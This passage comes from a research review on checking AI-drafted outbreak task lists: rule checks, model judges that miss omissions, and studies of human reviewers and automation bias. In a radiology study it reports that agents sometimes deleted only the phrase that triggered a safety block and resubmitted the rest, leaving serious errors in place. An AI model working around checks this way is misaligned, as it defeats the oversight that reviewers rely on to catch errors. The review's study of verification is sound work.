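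An agent with a tidy knowledge base should do better than that estimate. The models in MA-Bench had to find each fact in up to 240,000 characters of staff documents, while EpiPlanAgent receives one file of separate records for the disease. After feedback, EpiPlanAgent's lists lacked about 18% of the required actions. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but it makes sense that choosing from a list is easier than searching through a dozen documents.

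This advantage shrinks when an outbreak doesn't fit the stored rules, which can happen even with a known disease. One example is a 2026 outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America's Ebola Preparedness, With Thomas Bollyky*, Bollyky says the outbreak was unusually large by the time anyone reported it, partly because health workers lacked field tests that could identify the disease. The first known case dates from 24 April, but some epidemiologists suspect the virus had been spreading since January.

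Without tests, nobody can confirm a case, so an agent that follows the records exactly will leave out every action that requires a confirmed case. In the same way, it could leave mosquito control off a dengue list because the larvae count is missing. A person would see that the lack of a positive result means very little when there are no tests, and that the response has to start from suspected cases. The agent could do the same only if the compilers had planned for a shortage of tests or the model made the inference itself. Models in MA-Bench met requirements that depend on this kind of inference a third of the time.

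Apolitical's *LOVS* describes how information about the outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo was scattered across many organisations, so a responder in one health zone might not know what was happening in the next. An agent that drafts from a single case report cannot connect it to cases in a neighbouring zone unless someone gives the agent data on those cases.

Even a complete list may be unusable if staff or equipment are short. Suppose the guidelines require mosquito control at both a dormitory and a company within three days. A list with both tasks receives a full completeness score. But if the district has one crew that can treat only one site in that time, somebody has to decide where it goes first, whether to borrow another crew, and what to do at the untreated site in the meantime. The stored records described by Mao and colleagues have no field for the number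 of crews available, so the reviewer would have to supply that number.

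## Software checks before a person reads the draft

Software can find some errors in a draft without an expert's help. If the stored record allows three days for a task and the draft allows seven, a few lines of code can detect the mismatch. Other programs can check whether the tasks can be done in the order given, and a second language model can look for problems in the draft. Most published tests of such checks used hospital records, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the checks would work on outbreak task lists.

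### Comparing each line with the stored record

EpiPlanAgent's design suits checks by fixed rules, because the system fetches the whole file for a disease by exact name and writes its tasks in a format that software can read. Mao and colleagues also say the stored trigger conditions are often logical expressions, such as "Confirmed OR Suspected Case", which code can evaluate directly once someone has answered the yes-or-no questions in them.

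In an invented example, a district has a confirmed, locally acquired dengue case in August, linked to an earlier case in the same street. The district's knowledge base contains five actions.

| Stored action | Trigger condition | Stored party and limit | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investigate the case | Confirmed or suspected case | District CDC, 24 hours | District CDC, 24 hours |
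| 2. Search nearby homes for patients | Local infection | District CDC, 48 hours | Nothing |
| 3. Bring adult mosquitoes down to a safe level | Confirmed case and mosquito season | Mosquito-control team, 3 days | Mosquito-control team, 7 days |
| 4. Report the cluster | Two or more linked cases | District CDC, 2 hours | Hospital, 2 hours |
| 5. Monitor travelling companions | Infection abroad | Community health centre, 14 days | Nothing |

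The draft also orders two weeks' quarantine for the patient's classmates, which matches no stored action.

The program goes through the stored actions one at a time and skips any whose trigger is false. For the rest, it looks for the action in the draft and compares the responsible party and the deadline with the stored ones. Here it passes action 1, reports action 2 as missing, and flags the deadline of action 3 and the responsible party of action 4. It skips action 5 because the patient did not catch dengue abroad.

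The program misses the quarantine order because it starts from the stored actions and never checks a draft entry that matches none of them. A second pass that looks for each draft entry among the stored actions would catch it. The software should probably flag such entries but leave them in place, since staff sometimes have good reasons to add a task.

| Error | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
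| Omitted step | Yes, if the file contains the step and the trigger is marked true |
| Wrong deadline | Yes, if the stored limit is current |
| Wrong responsible party | Yes, if staff entered the right risk level |
| Invented step | Only with the second pass |
| Conflict with a standard | Only if the draft departs from a stored record that is itself correct |

Work requirements are the hardest field to check this way. Code can detect that the draft's wording differs from the record's, but not whether the difference matters. When the task is to trace a patient's movements, changing "14 days before the illness" to "14 days before isolation" is a serious error, while changing "clear standing water" to "eliminate breeding sites" is harmless. Code can also fail to match an entry to its record. If the record has "mosquito control" and the model writes "vector control", a program that compares words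 will wrongly report an omission. Having the model attach each record's identification number to its entry would solve this.

### When the trigger or the stored rule is wrong

Suppose a hospital in another province diagnosed the patient, and the model that read the case report wrongly placed the infection there. If the model outputs "no" for "local infection", the program skips action 2 and passes a draft that omits the search for other patients. If the model also outputs "yes" for infection abroad, the program will report that monitoring of travelling companions is missing, and a reviewer who trusts the program will add a pointless task. The draft and the check are based on the same wrong answers, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake. The reviewer could catch it if the software printed the yes-or-no answers above the task list.

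An outdated file causes a similar failure. Action 3 might still have the older Chinese guide's trigger, a Breteau index of at least 5. If nobody had counted larvae yet, the program would accept a draft without mosquito control. It would also flag a draft that followed the current protocol, because the second pass would find an entry whose trigger was not true. Both errors would steer the reviewer towards the wrong list. Storing each rule's source and date would at least let the software warn that a newer document exists.

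Research on clinical guidelines shows that fixed rules are useful but depend on the facts they are given. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract facts from patients' records and ordinary code to apply the guideline. Two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the code, and the researchers reviewed it before the tests. On one benchmark, 96% of the system's conclusions agreed with the reference answers, compared with 84% for the best method in which the same model applied the guideline itself. On another, the system's advantage was less than half a percentage point.

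The third benchmark was staging lung cancers. Code calculated the stage from the facts the model had extracted, but the result was exactly right in at most 32% of cases. Code applies a rule without slips, so most of these errors probably arose when the model read the record. Lu and colleagues used small models, and a stronger one should misread less. An agency could still test how accurately its system answers the trigger questions, separately from how well it drafts.

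### Planners that check how tasks fit together

A task list can match every stored record and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose the field team has 48 hours to catch mosquitoes and the laboratory has 24 hours to test them, with both periods starting at the same time. Both deadlines may match the records, but the laboratory's could pass before any mosquitoes arrive. To detect this conflict, software needs a record that the testing depends on the catching.

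*Soteria* (2026) describes such a check for language-model agents in general. Before a plan runs, a program tries to prove that each step's preconditions hold, that the plan can't get stuck partway, and that no route through it breaks a stated policy. If the proof fails, the system rejects the plan.

Li and colleagues published HTN-Verb, a planning framework for public health, in October 2026. HTN stands for hierarchical task network, a method that splits a large task into smaller ones until each is something a person can do. HTN-Verb does this with verbs at different levels. "Control" describes a goal, "organize" describes coordination, and "sample" describes work that someone can carry out on site. The researchers extracted 976 verbs from 108 official emergency documents and from posts by Chinese government accounts on the social network Weibo between 2020 and 2022. They sorted the verbs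 by level and by theme, such as medical treatment or material supply.

They then recorded three types of relation between tasks. A functional relation means that one task needs another's results, as the laboratory needs the mosquitoes. A temporal relation sets the order or timing. A logical relation sets the condition for starting a task, such as that two earlier tasks are both complete, or that at least one of them is. When relations conflict, the framework keeps functional relations over temporal ones, and temporal relations over logical ones.

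Suppose a schedule has spraying on Monday and the first mosquito count on Tuesday. The count has to come first because the team needs a baseline to judge whether the spraying worked. HTN-Verb would keep that dependency and change the timing. This is sensible if the count can move to Monday morning. If the software delays the spraying until Wednesday, infected mosquitoes keep biting for two more days and the crew may miss its legal deadline. Li and colleagues argue that timing is often adjustable, but they don't report testing other priority orders. For outbreak work, it would be safer to treat official deadlines as fixed and send any conflict to a person.

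### The village case study

Li and colleagues tried the framework on Village A, which has about 500 households and a clinic with two doctors. They compared the township government's emergency plan for the village with a plan generated from records of what people there did during the epidemic.

| Measure | Original plan | Generated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency themes covered | 7 | 12 |
| Different response verbs | 98 | 201 |
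| Responsible bodies | 12 | 21 |
| Share of verbs that describe hands-on work | 19% | 31% |
| Average share of other tasks reachable from a task through the network | 26% | 44% |
| Overall effectiveness score | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The overall score is much less impressive than it looks, because the generated plan scored well for containing the material that went into it. Its 12 themes, 201 verbs and 21 responsible bodies exactly match the researchers' counts from the village's response records. Most of the measures also reward length, as a completeness score does, and none of them shows whether a task was necessary or assigned to the right body. People still had to verify the relations between tasks, and no independent expert checked the results. Nobody has tried the generated plan in an outbreak or an exercise.

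The study's comparison of official plans with response records is more useful. Li and colleagues measured how similar the mixes of verbs in the texts were, on a scale from 0 (no verbs in common) to 1 (the same mix).

| Texts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Provincial and municipal plans | 0.83 |
| National and provincial plans | 0.73 |
| National and municipal plans | 0.70 |
| Municipal plans and response posts | 0.55 |
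| Provincial plans and response posts | 0.52 |
| National plans and response posts | 0.46 |

Official plans resembled each other more than any of them resembled the response posts. Some of this gap is expected, because posts written for the public use different language from government plans even when both describe the same work, and they leave out whatever officials chose not to publicise. But Li and colleagues attribute the likeness between plans partly to copying from one level of government to the next. If a city copied its plan from the province, checking a draft against both plans amounts to only one check. If both plans lack a task that staff always end up doing, such as staffing checkpoints, a draft without it will pass too. An agency could reduce this risk by adding tasks from its own past outbreaks to the file, marked as experience so that reviewers don't mistake them for legal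 requirements.

### Why model judges miss omissions

A model judge is a language model that checks or grades another model's output. It can process free text, so it could catch the change in meaning when "before isolation" replaces "before the illness", while simple code would detect only that the words differ. Its main weakness is that it often misses omissions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one known error. The researchers had removed a fact from the consultation in 298 copies and added or changed something in the other 202. They tried eight versions of a judge, varying whether it had to look for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

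The first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or a change, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

When a note omits something, the model judging it has no sentence to compare with the source, and the question "is anything missing?" doesn't specify what to look for. Rewording the instructions, asking repeatedly and having software rewrite the prompt all failed to make the judges usable. Most of these changes made a judge flag more or fewer notes of every kind.

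Listing the facts first and then checking each one helped. A model that hasn't seen the note lists the facts that came up in the consultation, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note. Fox and colleagues built one version that uses separate steps and another that does everything in a single prompt, with more room for the model to reason.

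| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged clean notes (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge, open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge, open question | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps, one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement in paired discrimination came from judging each fact separately. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its result from 0.57 to 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. How the software combines those verdicts also matters, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging the same verdicts, with no more false alarms.

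Both methods still miss most omissions. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts lack something important. At the rates for separate steps, the software would flag about seven of those 30 and two of the 70 good drafts, so a flag is worth following up. But 23 of the 91 drafts it passed would still be incomplete, so a pass should give little reassurance. It would lower the chance of an omission only from 30% to 25%, or to 22% with the single prompt.

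Real notes were also harder than the constructed ones. On 261 notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22% for separate steps and 44% for the single prompt, while detection rose to 52% and 85%. Some of those false alarms may have been genuine omissions that an earlier panel had not counted. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32% of the notes with omissions, with 5% false alarms. An agency would similarly have to set its threshold using its own drafts.

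A check on task lists can take the items to look for from the knowledge base, whereas Fox and colleagues' methods need a model to extract them from a conversation. The judge would only have to decide whether each required action is in the draft, which should be easier.

A software check could still miss a missing task if the draft mentions the action elsewhere. In 57 of the flawed notes, the researchers had removed a fact from its main place but left it repeated elsewhere. Checking in separate steps caught none of these errors, and the single prompt caught four. In a dengue list, an entry for a risk assessment might refer to "the results of mosquito control" when no entry sends a crew to do it. The check should therefore test whether the draft assigns each action to someone with a deadline.

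The method with separate steps was worse than all eight ordinary judges at detecting added or changed content, with a paired discrimination of only 0.66, because an invented statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts. An agency that used this method would need another check for invented steps.

### Learning what people usually include

A stored list can't cover everything that matters in a particular case. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's records doctors include in their summaries. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 sentences a doctor would most likely have used, and a language model checks the draft summary against them and flags any that it doesn't cover as possible omissions. Each check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 US cents.

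Two doctors reviewed the top ten flags for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 56.4% of the 250 flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. For flags from a system that used a language model to judge importance, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The doctors did not know which system had produced a flag, but every flag came with a short machine-written explanation that may have influenced them. The review also included no deliberately wrong flags to test how often the doctors would confirm one.

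Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the system missed, because that would have required reading every patient's full record. Their result shows that the system's flags are often worth checking, but a summary without flags may still have omissions.

An outbreak version of this method could learn from past task lists and might pick up practical work that official plans leave out. But if those lists were as incomplete as the handwritten ones in the Shanghai test, the model would also learn their gaps as normal. Few agencies will have thousands of past outbreaks to learn from. The method makes most sense as a supplement to a check against the rules.

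### Checking answers against several public-health sources

Software can also compare a draft with more than one source. The main published example in public health is *MEGA-RAG* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The system searches medical papers, WHO's document library and a database of biomedical facts, then writes several answers to the same question. If the answers disagree or lack support in the documents, it writes a clarifying question, searches again and revises.

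The system correctly answered 79% of 890 yes-or-no questions about public health. The same language model scored 67% without any documents and 63% with ordinary retrieval. Ordinary retrieval nearly halved the number of wrong "yes" answers, from 224 to 121, but almost tripled the number of wrong "no" answers, from 72 to 210. The full system gave 114 wrong "yes" answers and 71 wrong "no" answers. Adding documents can therefore make a model reject true statements, which in a task list would mean dropping required actions.

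Xu and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by more than 40%, but their main results measure whether the final yes-or-no answer was correct. They compared the answers' content in detail for only one question, about drinking silver-ion water to treat viral infections. The test included no task lists, deadlines or responsible bodies.

The approach also relies on finding agreement, which is a poor way to determine a local rule such as Shanghai's 24-hour deadline for investigations. Someone would have to specify which source takes priority in each place before the system could check deadlines.

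### Rules and a model judge together

Rules and judges miss different things, so it makes sense to use both. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination in October 2026 with six language-model agents that wrote entries in simulated hospital records. The 48 invented cases included tasks such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. Most cases had a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible mistake, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong lung.

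| Checks before each entry | Attempts with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic system permissions only | 19.4% |
| With 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| With fixed rules and a model judge | 13.2% |

The two layers together prevented about a third of the serious errors. The improvement from rules alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Most of the remaining errors did not come from failing to read the documents. In cases with a misleading document, the agents opened it 83% of the time whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited it as their source. A rule that checks whether a citation exists and belongs to the right patient will pass such a statement. The researchers also tried a larger model as judge with two of the agents, but it did not reduce errors further. The equivalent in an outbreak would be a case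 report with the wrong date of onset. Every entry in the task list could follow correctly from that date, and the list could pass both the rule and the judge.

About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. In the rules-only test, one rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks by rejecting any claim about a task's status that the designers had not allowed for. A similar rule for task lists would reject every sensible local addition. The agents could usually revise and continue, but one agent never saved its summary because the checks blocked it four times, although nothing was wrong with it.

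In 41 of the 170 attempts where the software correctly blocked something, a serious error still remained at the end. Sometimes the agent deleted only the phrase that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that human reviewers concentrate on statements the software can't verify. For an outbreak list, the software should also show the reviewer what it blocked and how the model changed the entry, because neither would be visible in the final draft.

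## Experiments on people who review machine drafts

No experiment found so far measures how many planted errors outbreak experts catch in a machine-drafted task list. The closest evidence comes from clinical work, where researchers have given doctors drafts or advice with known mistakes and measured how the doctors responded. Such experiments are scarce even in medicine. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on teaching junior doctors to edit software-drafted notes, points out that human review depends on reviewers being good at it and actually doing it. According to the paper, the published evidence on such notes addresses neither condition.

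### Good advice that doctors left out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), a large study, tested both the advice and the people who used it. Its benchmark has 100 cases from doctors' real requests to specialists for written advice, with ten cases from each of ten specialties, including infectious diseases.

Three board-certified doctors rated about 40 possible actions per case on a scale from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way. The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice.

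The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, which is encouraging for agents that draft from a knowledge base. But every model did worse on the variants, so an agency might get a worse task list for the same outbreak if another hospital worded the case report differently.

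The omission figure may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. But in a task list, an implied action is nearly as bad as a missing one, because nobody is assigned to do it.

The researchers then ran a randomised study in which 101 general doctors in the US each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases the doctors had only conventional resources, such as web searches and reference works. For two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use any tool they liked. The score for each plan combined precision, the share of its actions that the experts approved, with recall, the share of the approved actions that the plan contained:

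score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall was a weighted version of the completeness score used in Shanghai. Actions with severe consequences counted 24 times as much as those with mild ones.

The doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of the plan. If the doctors had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone, evidently because each included useful actions that the other had missed. Only 72 of the 101 doctors sent the assistant any messages, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case.

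*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an older trial with a similar result. Fifty doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These results apply only partly to outbreak work. The doctors started with an empty page and had to copy over anything useful from the chat. Someone who reviews a task list starts with the draft, so every entry, good or wrong, stays unless the reviewer deletes it. Reviewers would therefore probably lose fewer good suggestions than these doctors did, but the results don't show whether they would notice the wrong entries.

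### Wrong advice that doctors followed

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the results, the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objectively wrong statements. Unlike these doctors, model judges find wrong statements much more easily than omissions.

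Biro (2025) also studied notes that software writes from conversations between doctors and patients, but that study audited errors in the notes and did not test reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of such notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. If reviewers catch omissions and wrong statements at the same rate, most of the errors they miss will also be omissions.

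Clinicians did better in a preliminary study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Across 75 reviews of medical summaries, those who had the source text but no other help found 50.4% of the omissions. Summaries and patient messages are too different to compare the two results closely, but trained people missed about half of the omissions or more in both studies.

Wrong advice can also mislead people who would probably have got the answer right. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

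| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is an example of automation bias. The table probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

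Another experiment in Sánchez's review is closer to the problem of an omitted task. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An incomplete task list could lead planners to overlook an action that they would have remembered without the list. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

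People also follow bad advice from other people. The same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. An agency should therefore check a colleague's task list as carefully as a machine's.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its advice, even when they know about the risk and can choose whether to use the tool. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participants, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. The advice was free of errors for one group and contained serious errors in three of the cases for the other. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's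 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the group given the errors had significantly lower reasoning scores. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

### Evidence that editing removes errors

Other studies are more encouraging. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

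Reviewers of task lists are unlikely to do as well. A misheard word often looks odd, and a doctor who dictated the note remembers what it should say. A reviewer has neither clue when a task list omits the search for other dengue patients. But speech recognition also makes plausible errors. In one test that O'Kane and colleagues describe, the software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A reviewer who did not know the treatment might accept this, just as an official might accept a seven-day deadline for a task that must be done within three.

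Reviewers do make substantive corrections. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 200 AI-drafted notes with the final versions by 73 clinicians. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and only 7% language and style. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Nearly a third of the individual changes added material. But the sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, and the study didn't count the errors they missed.

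Clinicians also reject many drafts entirely. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers three live trials in which clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafted replies to patients. In one of those trials, they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Rejecting a poor draft is an effective safeguard when a new message is quick to write, but rejecting a task list creates more work because someone then has to write the whole list by hand.

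### How many errors remain after review

A simple formula shows how much these differences matter:

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share caught)

In Shanghai, lists drafted with the agent lacked 3.5 of every 20 required actions after feedback, while handwritten plans lacked 6.3. The table applies the same catch rates to both because an agency can also have someone review a handwritten plan.

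| Share caught | Source of the rate | Missing from an assisted list | Missing from a handwritten plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No review | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 25% | Patient messages, lower figure | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 33% | Patient messages, higher figure | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 50% | Medical summaries, no flags | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 60% | Medical summaries, with flags | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 88% | Speech-recognition notes | 0.4 | 0.8 |

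Even without review, the assisted list is more complete than the handwritten plan. A reviewer would have to catch 44% of the omissions in the handwritten plan to make it as complete as the unreviewed assisted list. If a reviewer also caught a quarter of the omissions in the assisted list, that figure would rise to 58%. So the agent is worth using to reduce omissions even if review is mediocre.

Mediocre review rarely produces a complete list. Suppose a draft lacks four required actions and the reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing each, independently of the others. The reviewer would find all four in only one such draft out of 81, or one in 16 if the chance of noticing each were one in two. An agency that treats the reviewer's signature as proof that nothing is missing will usually be wrong about such drafts.

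The figure of 3.5 missing actions may already reflect some human review. Mao and colleagues tested people who were using the agent, and their published scores don't separate its raw drafts from any changes the users made. If the users had caught a quarter of the omissions, the raw drafts would have lacked 4.7 actions. A second reviewer might then catch a smaller share than the table suggests, because the omissions that are easiest to spot would be gone.

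The formula also assumes that reviewers do no damage. A fuller version would be:

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share caught) + errors the reviewer adds

If a reviewer catches a quarter of the omissions but deletes one required action that looks unnecessary, the list lacks 3.6 actions, slightly more than before the review. Reviewers could easily make such a deletion, since the doctors in the study by Wu and colleagues left out many good suggestions. Software could reduce the risk by prompting reviewers for a reason whenever they delete an action that the stored rules require.

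### What helps reviewers catch more

More time should help, but none of these studies tested this by giving some reviewers more time than others. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one drafted note. That is three times as long as the whole process took in Shanghai after feedback, and reviewers must consult more outside documents for a task list than for a note. They will probably catch few additional omissions if they spend the extra time rereading the draft.

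Expertise also helps, but only partly. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others. In the emergency department study described earlier, the least experienced of six doctors was the only one who left a made-up mention of a splint in the notes. Both results concern wrong statements, and experience may help less with omissions. An expert who knows another city's rules may also be no better than a novice at spotting a wrong local deadline.

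Expertise also depends on practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In procedures done without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But planners who stop writing task lists could plausibly become worse at noticing what a list lacks. Writing a few lists by hand each year would be an easy precaution.

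Reviewers also need an easy way to check each entry. Sánchez suggests that AI may help more in mammography than in open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can quickly look at the area the software marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits task lists well. A reviewer can compare a deadline with the official rule in seconds if the rule is on the same line, but may not bother if the rule is in a 60-page document. The screen should show the official text itself, because a model's explanation of its answer can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

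The layout matters even more for omissions. A missing action has no row on a screen that lists only the draft's entries, but it appears as a blank space if the screen has a row for each action in the knowledge base, with the drafted entry beside it. The reviewer then has to decide whether the case calls for that action, which is much easier than remembering that it exists. No experiment seems to have tested this layout with task lists, and it can't reveal an action that the knowledge base lacks.

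Software flags help reviewers catch some of the omissions they would otherwise miss. When Bedi and colleagues highlighted source passages that a summary had probably omitted, clinicians found 60.3% of omissions, up from 50.4%, with no increase in review time. The researchers also report 79.0%, but that figure includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinicians did not identify. An agency should use the lower figure unless it requires reviewers to respond to every flag.

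Flags stop being useful if there are too many. To keep the expected share of unflagged omissions below 15%, Bedi and colleagues' system had to highlight about a quarter of the source sentences for short radiology reports, but between 62% and 72% for long, heavily condensed documents. It also needs at least 19 documents with known omissions to set its thresholds with 95% confidence. A district with a handful of dengue cases a year would take a long time to collect that many, although it could use lists from exercises.

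Reviewers could also write their own list before opening the draft, so that the draft doesn't influence their judgment. Wu and colleagues found that doctors and GPT-5.4 missed different things, which suggests that combining the two lists could work well. In Shanghai, people working by hand missed 31.3% of the required actions, and the agent's first draft missed 22.0%. If the two sets of omissions were unrelated, a combined list would miss only 0.313 × 0.220, or 6.9%, which is 1.4 actions in 20. If people missed everything that the agent missed, the combined list would miss 4.4 in 20, the same as the agent's draft alone. The true figure is probably between these two, because some actions are easy for everyone to forget.

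Writing a full list first would take nearly all the time the agent saves. A sensible compromise would be for the reviewer to take a few minutes to list the actions whose omission would do the most harm, such as searching for other patients, and then look for each one in the draft. A combined list would include the mistakes from each list, so the reviewer would still have to check every added entry against the rules.

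A second reviewer offers a similar benefit. If two people each catch a third of the omissions independently, together they catch 56%. An assisted list would lack 1.6 actions instead of 2.3. Two doctors judged the omissions that Lin and colleagues' software had flagged. Of the omissions that at least one doctor confirmed, both confirmed only about half. The reviewers should work separately, because someone who can see a colleague's signature may check less carefully.

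The four-step review proposed in Hong Kong would fit well with these measures, but an agency should also test its own reviewers. It could plant errors in practice drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, with separate counts for omissions, wrong deadlines and wrong responsible bodies. The results would be rough at first. If reviewers caught 10 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 51%. Even a rough estimate would be more useful than a record of signatures, which shows only that somebody approved each list.

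### What another round of feedback can fix

Iterative feedback gives an agency another chance to correct a list. A reviewer or field team reports a problem, the agent drafts a new version, and someone reviews it again. If reviewers caught a quarter of the remaining omissions in each round, three rounds would reduce 3.5 missing actions to about 1.5. But this assumes that reviewers are equally likely to notice every omission in every round. If they never think of half the missing actions, about 1.8 will remain after any number of rounds.

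Feedback works best when it gives the agent new information. For example, an expert might write that the county CDC, not the hospital, must report the cluster, or a field team might report many mosquitoes at a site that the first list left out. The agent can use either comment to correct the list. A request to "check the list again" adds no information, so the agent may repeat its first answer or change entries that were already right.

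Some errors produce evidence that leads to their correction. If a crew treats the wrong building, anyone counting mosquitoes at the right one should see that the count stays high. Other errors keep such evidence from being found, as the wrong *Candida auris* swabs in the Hong Kong study could have done. If the first list omits the door-to-door search for dengue patients, staff may report no new patients, and the agent may then draft a shorter second list, again without the search.

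To guard against this, feedback should distinguish "searched and found nobody" from "did not search". The reviewer should also check the second list against the full set of required actions, because comparing it only with the first list would miss anything the first list left out.

Wu and colleagues tested three setups, in which a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or a final model combined several independent answers. Adding models did not always improve the result. The gains depended on having a strong model do the last step, and models did 2.6 percentage points better on average when they reviewed another model's work than when they reviewed their own. Teams of models from different companies also outperformed teams from a single company, probably because their mistakes overlapped less. These results suggest that an agency that wants an automatic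 second opinion should use a strong model from a different company than the one that wrote the draft.

In the same study, doctors who sent GPT-5.4 more messages about a case did not write better plans, so more conversation may not help by itself. The doctors may have sent more messages about harder cases, which would hide a benefit, but the result does not support using the number of feedback rounds as a measure of quality.

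Each new round can also introduce errors, because the agent rewrites its entries. A deadline that an expert approved in the first version may be different in the second. The software should mark every change since the last approved version, including deletions, and the expert's approval should apply only to the version they read.

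## Surveys, official guidance and records from health agencies

Field epidemiologists were using language models at work by late 2024, mostly to write and fix code. There is much less evidence on whether health agencies use them to plan outbreak responses. Under official guidance, staff should check what the models produce, but most of the details of that check are left to the agency.

### What field epidemiologists use AI for

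The most detailed figures come from *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action* (2026), in which Smith, Girin and colleagues surveyed trainees, known as fellows, in the Canadian, US and European field epidemiology programmes. The programmes take graduates for two years, and fellows spend about three-quarters of that time working in public health agencies under experienced epidemiologists. Of 220 fellows, 105 answered.

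Two-thirds of those who answered (69) used AI in their work. The share among all fellows could be from 31%, if no nonrespondents used it, to 84%, if all of them did.

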